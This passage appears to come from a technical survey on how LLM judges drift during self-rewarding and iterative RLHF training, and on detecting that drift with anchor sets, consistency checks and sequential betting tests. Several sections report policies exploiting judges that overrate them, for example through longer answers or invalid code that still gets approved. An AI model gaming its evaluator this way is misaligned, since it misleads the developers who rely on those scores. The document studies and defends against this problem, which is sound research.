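Retraining made Sarr's judge worse and Wolf and colleagues' judges better. The most important difference is where the labels came from. When the policy found answers that Wolf and colleagues' current judge overrated, the gold model's next set of labels could reveal the error. Sarr's baseline judge was updated on the policy's new strings without any information about their true quality, so nothing corrected its errors.

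Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared a frozen judge with two ways of retraining it, neither of which uses new gold labels. One retrains the judge on the policy's new answers with synthetic labels. The other goes back to the original gold-labelled comparisons and gives more weight to those that resemble what the policy writes now. If π₀ is the original policy and πₜ the current one, the weight of a comparison between a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l is:

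w = [πₜ(y_w) πₜ(y_l)] / [π₀(y_w) π₀(y_l)]

In practice they flatten these weights heavily because the raw ratios vary too much. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the final policy's answers to reference answers.

| Policy and task | Frozen judge | Synthetic labels | Reweighted gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
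| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

Synthetic labels did worse than no retraining in three of the four cases. The evidence is fairly thin, since only the first row averages several runs, and the synthetic-label result varied widely across those runs. The reweighted labels did best in every row, but only part of their advantage comes from the judge, because that method also changes the penalty to one for moving away from the previous stage's policy instead of the original policy. In a separate single-run test on summaries, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7.

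Updating a judge without outside labels isn't always harmful either. Sarr's judge that updated every ten steps received no true labels after self-play began, yet the policy trained against it still beat the one trained against the frozen judge. Sarr suggests that a frozen judge stops adapting in ways the policy may need, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Retraining the judge on true labels doesn't guarantee success either. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) simulates each answer as a point in ten-dimensional space, with true quality falling as distance from a target grows. The judge is a small neural network retrained on the true quality of the policy's latest answers. The policy first moves toward the target, then drifts away. Each time the judge corrects an error, the policy has already moved to another region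 that the judge overrates.

Using a bigger judge and keeping every past answer in the training data largely fixed this. The bigger judge had layers of 256 units instead of 32, which gave it enough capacity to represent the true standard. Increasing the number of recent answers from 50 to 500 did not reliably help. These results fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping all the old comparisons works best. Outside labels are useful only if the judge can learn from them and retain what it learns.

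Gauthier and colleagues also found a use for referee drift. If a judge gives an essay 4 points, then gives it 3 after retraining on true labels, the drop suggests that the essay was overrated. Their method uses such changes between successive judges as a correction when choosing which answers to train on. In an experiment with a small language model, the direction of the change correctly showed whether the judge was overrating or underrating an answer in about 93 per cent of cases. Excluding ties, the policy trained this way beat the standard one in 54.6 per cent of comparisons on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. With direct access to the true standard, a related correction raised this to 63.2 per cent. The inference depends on true labels, because if a judge retrains on its own verdicts, a lower score may only mean that its preferences have changed.

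### What toy worlds and gold models leave out

Sarr's world has no language and no prompts, and he tried only one size of world and one kind of network. The speed of the collapse probably depends heavily on that size, since a policy can settle on one string out of 4,096 much faster than on one style of essay. The experiment shows that a loop can fail in this way, but not how many rounds the failure would take with a language model.

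All these simulations also keep the judge and the policy in separate networks, so they leave out drift caused by shared weights. Gauthier and colleagues list self-rewarding models as future work.

Using a gold model brings language back into the simulation, but the gold model is still only a model of human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, which can arise when an answer only looks right. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write longer answers will raise both scores, and the simulation will wrongly record a real gain. Their gold model was also perfectly consistent, always choosing the answer it scored higher, whereas human raters disagree with one another and with themselves.

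Replacing the gold model is one way to test whether a result depends on it. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summary experiment using GPT-4.1 nano both to label the training data and to judge the results. Their method again beat the frozen judge, by 70.4 to 57.0 per cent. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one gold model, though it does not rule out errors that language models share.

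The gold standard can also be far from what a reader would call quality. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the "true" quality of an answer is how predictable its words are to a frozen copy of Llama 3.2 1B. A fluent falsehood could score well by that standard, so the comparison on TruthfulQA, which uses a different model as judge, is more informative.

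## Scoring the same answers again with each round's judge

Developers of a real loop can't check a judge's scores against true quality, but they can keep the first policy's answers as an anchor set and have every later judge score them again. These scores fill the first column of the judge-by-policy grid: J₀(π₀), J₁(π₀), J₂(π₀) and so on.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a loop that trains its own judge. The model is small and old by current standards, but the paper's measurements show the judge drifting and the policy improving in the same run.

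### Training the judge as well as the policy

Yuan and colleagues had trained their model mainly to write better answers and hoped that its judging would improve too, whereas Wu and colleagues trained the judging directly. Their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays three roles. As *actor*, it writes seven answers to each prompt. As *judge*, it scores each answer eleven times, each time out of five, and the training program averages the scores. As *meta-judge*, it reads two of the eleven verdicts on an answer and decides which follows the rubric more accurately.

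The actor learns from pairs of answers, as in the earlier loop, except that the program prefers shorter answers when the scores are close. To build the judge's training pairs, the program picks the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores varied most. The meta-judge compares the verdicts on that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the program ranks them by wins. The top- and bottom-ranked verdicts become a DPO training pair. No person or outside model checks the meta-judge's choices.

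Wu and colleagues tested how the judge's scoring had changed by having the original Llama model write seven answers to each of a fixed list of prompts, then having the judges from successive rounds score them. The average score for these same answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds.

The meta-judge's choices suggest why. When two verdicts gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second, so the judge was being trained to give higher scores. The meta-judge also became more biased toward the verdict it read first. When two verdicts gave the same score, it chose the first 48 per cent of the time in the first round and 88 per cent in the second. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge on these pairs after two rounds, but the judge could still change in the last two because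 it shares its weights with the actor.

### Inflated scores and better answers in one run

Over the same four rounds, the policy improved on AlpacaEval 2, an outside test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday prompts with a fixed set of answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The policy's win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent.

The table shows this alongside the judge's performance on two fixed sets of answers. One set has about 170 pairs of answers written by the original model, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. For the other, people ranked answers to 190 prompts. The second row shows the model after Wu and colleagues trained it on some examples of judging, before self-play began.

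| Model | Ties on the GPT-4 pairs | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 56.0% | 62.8% | 22.9% |
| After judging examples | 17% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 10% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 23% | 55.1% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 23% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 22% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 39.4% |

The paper does not list the share of ties, but it follows from two figures that the paper does give. If a is the judge's agreement with GPT-4 when ties are left out, and A is its agreement when each tie counts as half, then A = (1 − t)a + t/2, where t is the share of ties. Solving for t gives:

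t = (a − A) / (a − ½)

After the first round, a was 57.23 per cent and A was 56.54, so about 10 per cent of the pairs were tied. After the second, 23 per cent were tied. The judge now gave higher scores and also tied some answers that it used to score differently.

Whether the judge got better is less clear. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose by six points after self-play began, but it finished only 1.5 points above the original model, and the test has so few pairs that chance alone can easily move the figure by four points. Its agreement with people dipped, peaked in the second round and then fell back to where it had started. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later decline came from a growing difference between the model's own answers and the human answers in the test. Overall, the judge's severity changed a lot, but its discrimination ended about where it began, at least by the human standard.

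The policy could still improve under such a judge because training uses only the order of the scores within each prompt. Averaging eleven verdicts helped to preserve that order. The judge also began to award scores of 4.5, 4.75 or 4.9, although the rubric specifies whole numbers, and these fractions preserved some distinctions near the top of the scale. But the scores had less and less room to rise. An average score of 4.1 can rise by 0.9 points, but one of 4.7 can rise by only 0.3. Wu and colleagues name this crowding as a limitation because it made further improvements hard to detect.

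Most of the policy's gain also came without training the judge. A control run without the meta-judge started from the same win rate of 25.5 per cent and reached 35.5, so about ten of the fourteen points came without it. GPT-4 supplied both the win rate and one set of labels for the judge, so the outside confirmation reflects another model's preferences rather than people's.

### Comparing each judge with the one before

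An average score can stay the same while the judge reorders the answers. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tested for this by having two successive judges rank the same answers. They worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters, which were poor at scoring answers from written instructions, so they calculated a score from the model's probabilities instead:

r(y) = log πₜ(y) − log π₀(y)

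An answer y scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. In each round, the current policy writes five answers to a prompt, and the current and previous models both rank them. Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five answers form ten pairs. If the two judges order eight pairs the same way and two the opposite way, τ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues convert this into a consistency rate, C = (τ + 1)/2, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way, here 0.8. In training, they weight the judge's preference by C and the reverse preference by 1 − C, here 0.8 and 0.2, so the model learns less when the two judges disagree.

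In an ordinary self-rewarding loop built on Llama 3, C was 0.39 in one comparison of successive judges and 0.46 in the next. Two random rankings would average 0.5. The judges picked the same best and worst answers for 3 per cent of prompts in the first of these comparisons and 12 per cent in the second, against 5 per cent expected by chance. The labels from these picks were close to noise, which made the policy worse. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and mathematics tests peaked at 81.0 per cent after one round of self-rewarding and fell to 68.6 per cent by the fifth. With the consistency weighting, accuracy reached 83.7 per cent in the third round and was still 82.7 per cent in the fifth.

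Low consistency was thus a useful warning in this experiment, but high consistency did not mean that training was going well. In the weighted loop, C stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 after the first round, including the rounds in which accuracy had begun to fall. The judges' verdicts had largely stopped changing, but they ranked no more than 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. Consistency also isn't independent evidence when the loop trains for it.

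Some of the benefit did not depend on measuring C. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured value with a constant chosen by hand, accuracy after two rounds was 81.3 per cent instead of 83.4 with Llama 3, and 50.0 instead of 50.5 with Llama 2.

Two judges can also disagree within a single round. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's written verdicts with the preferences implied by its probabilities, using a score similar to Wang and colleagues'. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on 48 to 52 per cent of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

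Some of those pairs came from the previous round's training data, and for them the disagreement may also indicate drift. The model has just been trained on the previous judge's labels, so its probabilities reflect them. When the current written verdict contradicts those probabilities, Zhou and colleagues interpret this mainly as the current judge disagreeing with the previous one.

On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, the verdicts on which the two judges agreed were more accurate than those of either judge alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the judges to agree and used only the pairs on which they agreed to train the policy. After three rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent, whereas the ordinary loop left it almost unchanged at 10.7 per cent.

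The one discouraging result was that in the ordinary loop with a stronger version of Mistral, the shared verdicts gradually became less accurate. Judges that share weights can acquire the same error and then agree on it.

### How to read each signal

*A shift in the average score* usually means the judge has become stricter or more lenient, and it takes few answers to detect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of old and new judge versions and found that re-scoring 20 essays reliably caught four of the changes. The smallest change, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, took about 100 essays. Li turns this kind of re-scoring into a formal statistical alarm.

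The size of the measured shift depends on which answers are in the anchor set, so an anchor set can detect a change in severity without giving the right correction for it. When Zhang and Yang tested a newer Gemma model on research proposals, it was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their specially constructed anchors but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, where the difference could have been chance. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors instead understated the shift, at 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool.

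A higher average can also make a judge look merely lenient when it is barely distinguishing between answers. Zhang and Yang's newer Mistral judge raised the average by 0.45 standard deviations, but it gave almost every proposal the same score.

*Crowding at the top of the scale* occurs when a change in severity causes a loss of discrimination. Suppose two essays score 4.2 and 4.8 on a scale that stops at 5, and the judge becomes half a point more generous. They now score 4.7 and 5.0, so the gap between them has halved. A wider scale or a direct comparison of the two essays would still show the difference between them.

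*Ties* show more directly whether a judge can tell answers apart. A few are harmless, since some answers are equally good, but a rising share on the same answers is a warning sign. Zhang and Yang's collapsed Mistral judge tied 86 per cent of pairs. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored part of the spread, and the same model did not collapse on code reviews. A judge that passes or fails with one prompt on one kind of text may therefore do the opposite with another prompt or kind of text, for example passing on code but failing on essays.

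*Position and length bias* are changes in what the judge rewards, not in how severe it is. To measure position bias, researchers present the same two answers in both orders and count how often the verdict flips. Yang and colleagues found that it flipped in 32 per cent of cases with the smallest Qwen3 model and in 12 to 15 per cent with successive MiniMax models. If the order is random, these flips add noise, which weakens the judge's discrimination. To measure length bias, Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to an answer. The filler's effect fell from 0.55 with the smallest Qwen3 to about 0.13 with the MiniMax models.

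Length bias is more dangerous than position bias in self-play, because a policy can learn to write longer answers but can't control which answer the judge reads first. In Zhou and colleagues' ordinary loop with the stronger Mistral, average answer length grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters over three rounds. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16 to 28 per cent, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 23.5 to 24.0 per cent.

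*Rank agreement with the previous judge* stays the same if the new judge is only harsher or more lenient. A low value shows that the judges order the answers differently, but some of that difference is noise, which can be estimated by having one judge score the same answers twice. When Zhang and Yang's Qwen and Gemma judges did this, rank agreement (τ) between the two passes ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. Between old and new versions it was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.51 for Gemma, so both new judges had changed the order by more than noise would explain.

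Repeating the test with a second judge is a useful control. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, had two judges re-score the same 150 answers after a day. Gemini's labels had shifted although the researchers had changed nothing. In 95.3 per cent of cases, Claude repeated its earlier decision on whether the answer endorsed a biased claim, so a fault in the answers or the procedure was unlikely to explain Gemini's shift.

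Even a real change in ranking may be an improvement. The new Gemma separated sound proposals from flawed ones almost four times as widely as the old one did, and it could hardly have done that without changing the order. High agreement between judges can also be misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judges by making small edits to the material. At a comparable level of stability, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring edits that did not affect quality but only 0.319 for responding to edits that did. Two such judges might agree mostly because both overlook the same differences.

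*Agreement with outside labels* is the only one of these signals that can show whether the judge got better or worse, provided the labels are good. Chu and colleagues tested each round's judge on a fixed set of labelled pairs and found that its accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. The choice of statistic also matters. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, the new judge marked essays 133 points lower. Its correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, but its weighted kappa, which also penalises differences in level, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. The judge had mainly become harsher, but someone who looked only at kappa could conclude that it had become worse at telling good essays from bad.

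Outside labels also lose their value if developers tune the judge on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six versions of a judge's prompt, all tested on the same 54 expert-scored software repositories. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and checking steps did not raise agreement past a ceiling. The sixth version kept the rubric unchanged but required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose by 9.3 points to 51.9 per cent, or only five more repositories. The researchers had tuned the prompt on ten cases, and they report that it came to fit those ten instead of human judgment in general. Developers should keep an anchor set out of judge tuning, just as they keep a test set out of training.

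Zhang and Yang suggest an order for these checks, which take about 200 scoring calls in total. The first check is for a collapse, meaning that more than half of the scores fall on a single value or that the judge barely separates good anchors from flawed ones. The second is whether the ranking has changed by more than repeated scoring would explain. They suggest treating a shift in the average as a change in severity only after both checks. They chose the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the order is probably more dependable than the thresholds.

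### Leniency that old answers cannot reveal

All of these measurements can miss drift if the answers come only from the old policy. Suppose a new judge adds a whole point to any essay that opens with a personal anecdote and scores every other essay as before. If 2 per cent of the old essays open that way, their average rises by 0.02, too little to notice. If the policy has since learned to open 90 per cent of its essays that way, its average rises by 0.9. The developers would re-score the old essays, find no drift, and credit the policy with nearly a full point of progress.

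The inflation in the loop's score is the average of Jₜ(y) − J₀(y) over the *new* policy's answers, while an old anchor set estimates that average over the *old* policy's answers. In the earlier example grid, these were 0.16 and 0.12, so the anchor set underestimated the inflation. An anchor set can also overestimate it if the judge starts to score differently a kind of answer that the policy no longer writes, since that drift has no effect on the loop.

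*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) gives an example of how much a judge can overlook in answers of a new kind. It compared two checkpoints of a model trained to write code. At the later one, most of the code was no longer valid and could not have run, yet the judge's score dropped by less than three points. Of the later answers that the judge approved, 59 per cent were invalid. The drop was small partly because the score counts a task as solved if the judge approves any one of many attempts. But the judge also approved code that could not run, and an anchor set of working programs would not have revealed this. Singh and colleagues' judges had a milder form of the problem, because their accuracy on older models' answers overstated their accuracy on newer ones.

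One remedy is to keep the old judge and have both judges score the new answers. Wang and colleagues' method does this with rankings, having the previous model rank answers that the current policy has just written. Comparing only neighbouring rounds can miss drift that builds up over several updates. If each of five updates reverses the order of 10 per cent of the pairs in a fixed set, the first and last judges could disagree on as many as half of them. Keeping the first judge as well makes that drift visible. If both judges overrate answers that contain anecdotes, however, only labels from outside the loop can expose the shared bias.

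Developers who no longer have the old judge can test the current one by adding the new style to old answers. If they suspect that the judge has come to favour anecdotes, they can give some saved essays an anecdotal opening, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the judge's scores for the two versions. They can repeat the test on any earlier judge they still have to see whether the preference is new. This method detects only preferences that someone has thought to test for. To find others, developers can add a random sample of each round's answers to the anchor set, have people label them, and have every later judge score them.

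## Watching a deployed judge for silent changes

When a loop retrains its own judge, developers know when to score the old answers again, but a judge behind an API can change at any time without notice.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often deployed models change silently. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the first word or symbol of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, but a lasting jump suggests that the provider has changed the model, its hidden instructions or the machines that run it. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a judge used for a month of self-play would have about a 7 per cent chance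 of changing. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, and no provider confirmed a specific change.

This test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it needs the endpoint to return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, do so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without probabilities by finding prompts whose replies change markedly after even a tiny change to the model. Some APIs also return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the version in use. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) trained models with a DeepSeek judge and checked the judge's fingerprint on every call. The paper warns that without a fingerprint, even an exact version name cannot rule out a silent change.

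None of these checks shows whether the judge now scores essays differently. A hardware change could set off an alarm without changing any scores, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to rescore the anchor set.

Known replacements show how much a new judge can alter a published score. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out long tasks, scored a run at 80.39 per cent in March 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. By July that judge was no longer available to the researchers, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the same run at 77.27 per cent. The new judge checked that files existed instead of trusting the agent's word, so part of the drop may be a correction. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports a "notably stricter" replacement judge for one category of its benchmark for scientific agents, and Ai2 re-scored its public leaderboard to keep the comparisons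 fair. *DeepResearch Bench*, a test of AI systems that write research reports, switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025 and has since replaced that judge too. The researchers knew about the replacement in all three cases, but a silent one would have made the *OneDayAgent* run look three points worse with no explanation.

### Betting on the anchors

In *Who Drifted*, Li proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. A company monitors a product, such as a chatbot, with a cheap judge that scores every answer and a stronger judge that scores a sample. A main monitor raises an alarm if quality appears to fall. Li adds an anchor set with human labels. At regular intervals, the current strong judge rescores one anchor drawn at random. Only a change in the judge can systematically move these scores.

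The test for such a change is a series of bets by an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets on each re-scored anchor. One bet, that the judge has become harsher, pays off when the judge scores an anchor lower, relative to its human label, than the original judge did on average. The odds are fair if the judge has not changed, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. If the judge has become harsher, the winnings tend to compound. *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024) describes the general method as a game in which the researcher rejects a hypothesis once the player has won too much.

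In the formula, all scores run from 0 to 1. If the judge gives an anchor the score y and its human label is h, the rescaled gap is:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Let g₀ be the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. Each new reading multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

1 + λ(g₀ − g) for the bet that the judge is harsher

1 + λ(g − g₀) for the bet that the judge is more lenient

The stake, λ, may depend on earlier readings but not on the current one. Capping the stake keeps wealth from going negative, as *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) explains for tests of this kind. Here the caps are 1/(1 − g₀) for the first bet and 1/g₀ for the second.

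Suppose g₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, and that people scored an anchor 0.75 but the judge now scores it 0.50. Then g is 0.375, and the "harsher" bet grows by 10 per cent. One such result is weak evidence that the judge has changed, since judges and people often disagree. It would take 49 such gains in a row to turn one unit into 100.

Li runs both bets for every scoring criterion, which makes ten bets for five criteria, and the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100. If the judge has not changed, the chance that a given bet *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 could expect to finish with more than the one unit they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. This result is called Ville's inequality, and *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) explains how it limits false alarms no matter when the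 researcher decides to stop. With ten bets, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it. The same kind of test can help researchers decide whether a loop should keep a new policy.

The alarm would be slightly more sensitive if it sounded when the average of the ten bets reached 10. That average is also a fair game, so the same 10 per cent limit on false alarms would hold. Whenever one bet reaches 100, the average is at least 10, so this alarm can never come later than Li's.

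### How many readings a small change needs

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers that people rated on five criteria, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit post summaries rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li ran every condition 60 times. The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. To simulate a realistic version change, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient and raised the average score on each criterion by at most about 0.07.

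| Anchor set | Re-scoring | Readings after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors | Every 20th item | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 anchors | Every 8th item | About 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 anchors | Every 5th item | 180 | 100% | 83% |

The anchor set's size and the re-scoring frequency increased together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Frequency probably matters more, because each check draws only one anchor, and a larger set makes the sample more representative without adding readings. At the highest setting, the typical alarm on HelpSteer2 came about 500 items, or 100 readings, after the change.

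Li compared the betting test with the common practice of running a z-test after every new reading, at the 5 per cent level, to check whether the recent average gap differs from the baseline. Repeating the test this way makes a false alarm more likely. The z-test raised false alarms on 75 per cent of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67 per cent of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3 per cent on each for the betting test. Page–Hinkley, a more careful classical method, kept false alarms to 8 per cent on HelpSteer2 and 3 per cent on TL;DR, but detected the version change in only 8 and 40 per cent of runs, respectively. It also needed unchanged streams to set its threshold.

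The 60 runs all reuse one set of stored scores, so they show how much random draws affect the result for this particular change of judge, not how well the test would detect other changes. In the simulation, an unchanged judge also repeats its stored score exactly, whereas a live judge's scores vary between readings. With a live judge, a baseline from a single pass would be slightly wrong, and over a long enough stream the test could flag that error as drift. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

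### Deciding whether the product or the judge changed

With two alarms, Li's rule gives one of three verdicts:

- *None*, if neither alarm sounds.
- *Judge*, if the anchor alarm sounds alone, before the main alarm, or within a set number of items after it.
- *System*, if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow within that number of items.

The waiting period, or guard window, is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores fed to the main monitor, which may raise an alarm before the anchor monitor does and wrongly attribute the drop to the product. In one test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors and a reading every 20 items, the rule wrongly returned "system" in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. With 200 anchors and a reading every five items, it did so in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and five of the TL;DR runs.

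Li also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In half of the runs, the system also got worse. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system alone in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. Widening the window to 300 items cut this to 10. On TL;DR, the same errors fell from five to none because the larger shift triggered the anchor alarm sooner. A wider window delays a correct "system" verdict but does not make it less likely.

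Making the main monitor more sensitive without adding anchor readings can make attribution less accurate. On HelpSteer2, as Li had the strong judge score more of the product's answers, the share of runs where the judge had become harsher but the system was wrongly blamed rose from 3 to 33 per cent.

If both the judge and the product change, the intended verdict is "judge", because the main monitor's evidence is no longer reliable. The product may still have got worse, so the company has to assess it again with a judge it trusts. The verdict also covers causes outside the judge model, since a new scoring prompt or a fault in the code that reads the judge's replies could move the anchors too. Yang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in an experiment with debating judges, where their program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. They had not kept the raw replies,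 so they could not tell how much this had affected the results. Saving the replies would let developers check for such faults after an alarm.

The main monitor can't detect when a judge becomes more lenient, because the monitor checks only for falling scores. This is partly why the rule never identified the system as the cause after the judge changed to a more lenient version. Leniency can also hide a real decline. If the product gets worse by 0.07 and the judge becomes more lenient by 0.07, the average score stays the same, and only the anchors can reveal the change.

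In self-play the risk is reversed, since developers are looking for rising scores. Li did not test the race in that direction. A training loop would need a version of the rule in which an apparent gain starts the waiting period, and developers accept the gain only if the anchors trigger no alarm during that period.

### Checking the judge once per round

A loop that changes its judge only between rounds does not have to draw anchors one at a time. The new judge can score the whole set before the next round begins, and the developers can compare each score with the old judge's score for the same anchor. The human label cancels out of this comparison:

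(new score − label) − (old score − label) = new score − old score

Labels are therefore unnecessary for detecting a shift in the average, though developers still need them to find out whether the new judge is better. Pairing also removes the variation between anchors, which slows down Li's test. The number of anchors needed is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² s² / δ²

Here δ is the shift and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed shifts. For a single check with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. Ten rounds with five criteria involve 50 tests, so keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent means running each test at the 0.1 per cent level, which raises (z₁ + z₂)² to about 17.1.

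Li's results allow an estimate of s. The judges scored HelpSteer2 in steps of 0.25, and Li reports the share a of scores that were identical between the old and new versions. If the rest differed by exactly one step, then s² = (1 − a) × 0.25² − δ². The table applies this formula to the lenient version change.

| Criterion | Average shift | Identical scores | Anchors for one check | Anchors per round, ten rounds and five criteria |
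|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +0.072 | 62.6% | 28 | 60 |
| Helpfulness | +0.064 | 63.6% | 36 | 78 |
| Complexity | +0.050 | 72.5% | 47 | 101 |
| Coherence | +0.022 | 82.5% | 170 | 369 |

These are minimum figures, because larger disagreements would increase s. Still, about 100 anchors per round should usually reveal a shift of 0.05 on this scale. A shift half as large would need about four times as many anchors if the judges disagreed as often. With 50 anchors, the paired check would detect the shift in helpfulness about half the time, even at the stricter level. Li's sparsest setting, with about 50 readings, detected the version change in 7 per cent of runs.

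Other studies give numbers of the same order of magnitude. Sunkavalli needed 20 essays to detect most version changes and about 100 to detect the smallest. Zhang and Yang say that diagnosing the type of change takes at least about 24 anchors, provided the judge still separates good proposals from bad ones. They recommend a larger check when the result is close to a threshold.

Developers who check a commercial judge only between rounds cannot tell when it changed. If the provider replaces the judge just after a round begins, the new version may label thousands of pairs before anyone notices. Mixing anchors into the round and applying the betting test would warn the developers earlier, since Li's alarm typically came within about 500 items. They could then discard the recent labels instead of the whole round.

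An alarm is less informative when the judge shares weights with the policy, because the judge is already known to have changed. The size of the shift is more useful. With 100 anchors and the variation estimated for helpfulness, its margin of error is about ±0.03. If the loop shows a gain of 0.05 and the anchor scores have moved by 0.04, the shift could account for the whole gain.

After an alarm, anchors can also help correct the scores. In Sunkavalli's test, an anchor-based correction reduced the false decline after a change of judge from 133 points to 0.1. According to Sunkavalli, 30 to 100 anchors are enough to remove most of the error that this method can correct. The correction does not settle disagreements about individual essays. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two judges disagreed on 33 per cent of proposals about whether they passed the acceptance threshold,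 and a correction fitted on the anchors still left 19 per cent in dispute. If the loop trains on which answer wins, it is safer to rescore the affected answers with one judge.

### Changes that the anchors can miss

Human labels can go out of date. If a company decides that good answers should be much shorter, labels from before that decision no longer represent its standard. A judge that follows the new policy will set off the alarm, even though it has changed in the right way. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically, but this is imperfect because human graders' standards also change.

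Li's test can also miss drift in a single topic, because it pools anchors from all topics. Suppose a judge becomes 0.20 more lenient on programming questions and stays the same on everything else. If programming makes up one-sixth of the anchors, the average rises by only 0.03. Testing six topics separately would show the programming shift at its full size, but each test would get only a sixth of the readings, and the alarm threshold would rise from 100 to 600. A change that affected every topic would then take longer to detect. Li pooled the anchors on the assumption that most changes to a judge affect every topic, which the two changes in these experiments are not enough to establish.

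## Frozen reference judges scoring successive policies

Anchors can show that a judge has changed, but not whether the policy has improved. Most studies of language self-play therefore also use a frozen reference judge from outside the loop. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the outside judge and found that answers improved by GPT-4's standard while their own judge's scores inflated. Drift in the loop's judge can't by itself raise the outside judge's scores, but the outside judge makes its own errors.

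### GPT-4 as the outside judge

Yuan and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the frozen reference judge. They trained their first model only on the human-written examples and produced the second and third in the two rounds of self-play. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed.

The second model won 55.5 per cent of its comparisons with the first and lost 11.7 per cent. The third won 47.7 per cent of its comparisons with the second and lost 12.5 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 per cent for the first model to 15.4 per cent for the second and 20.4 per cent for the third.

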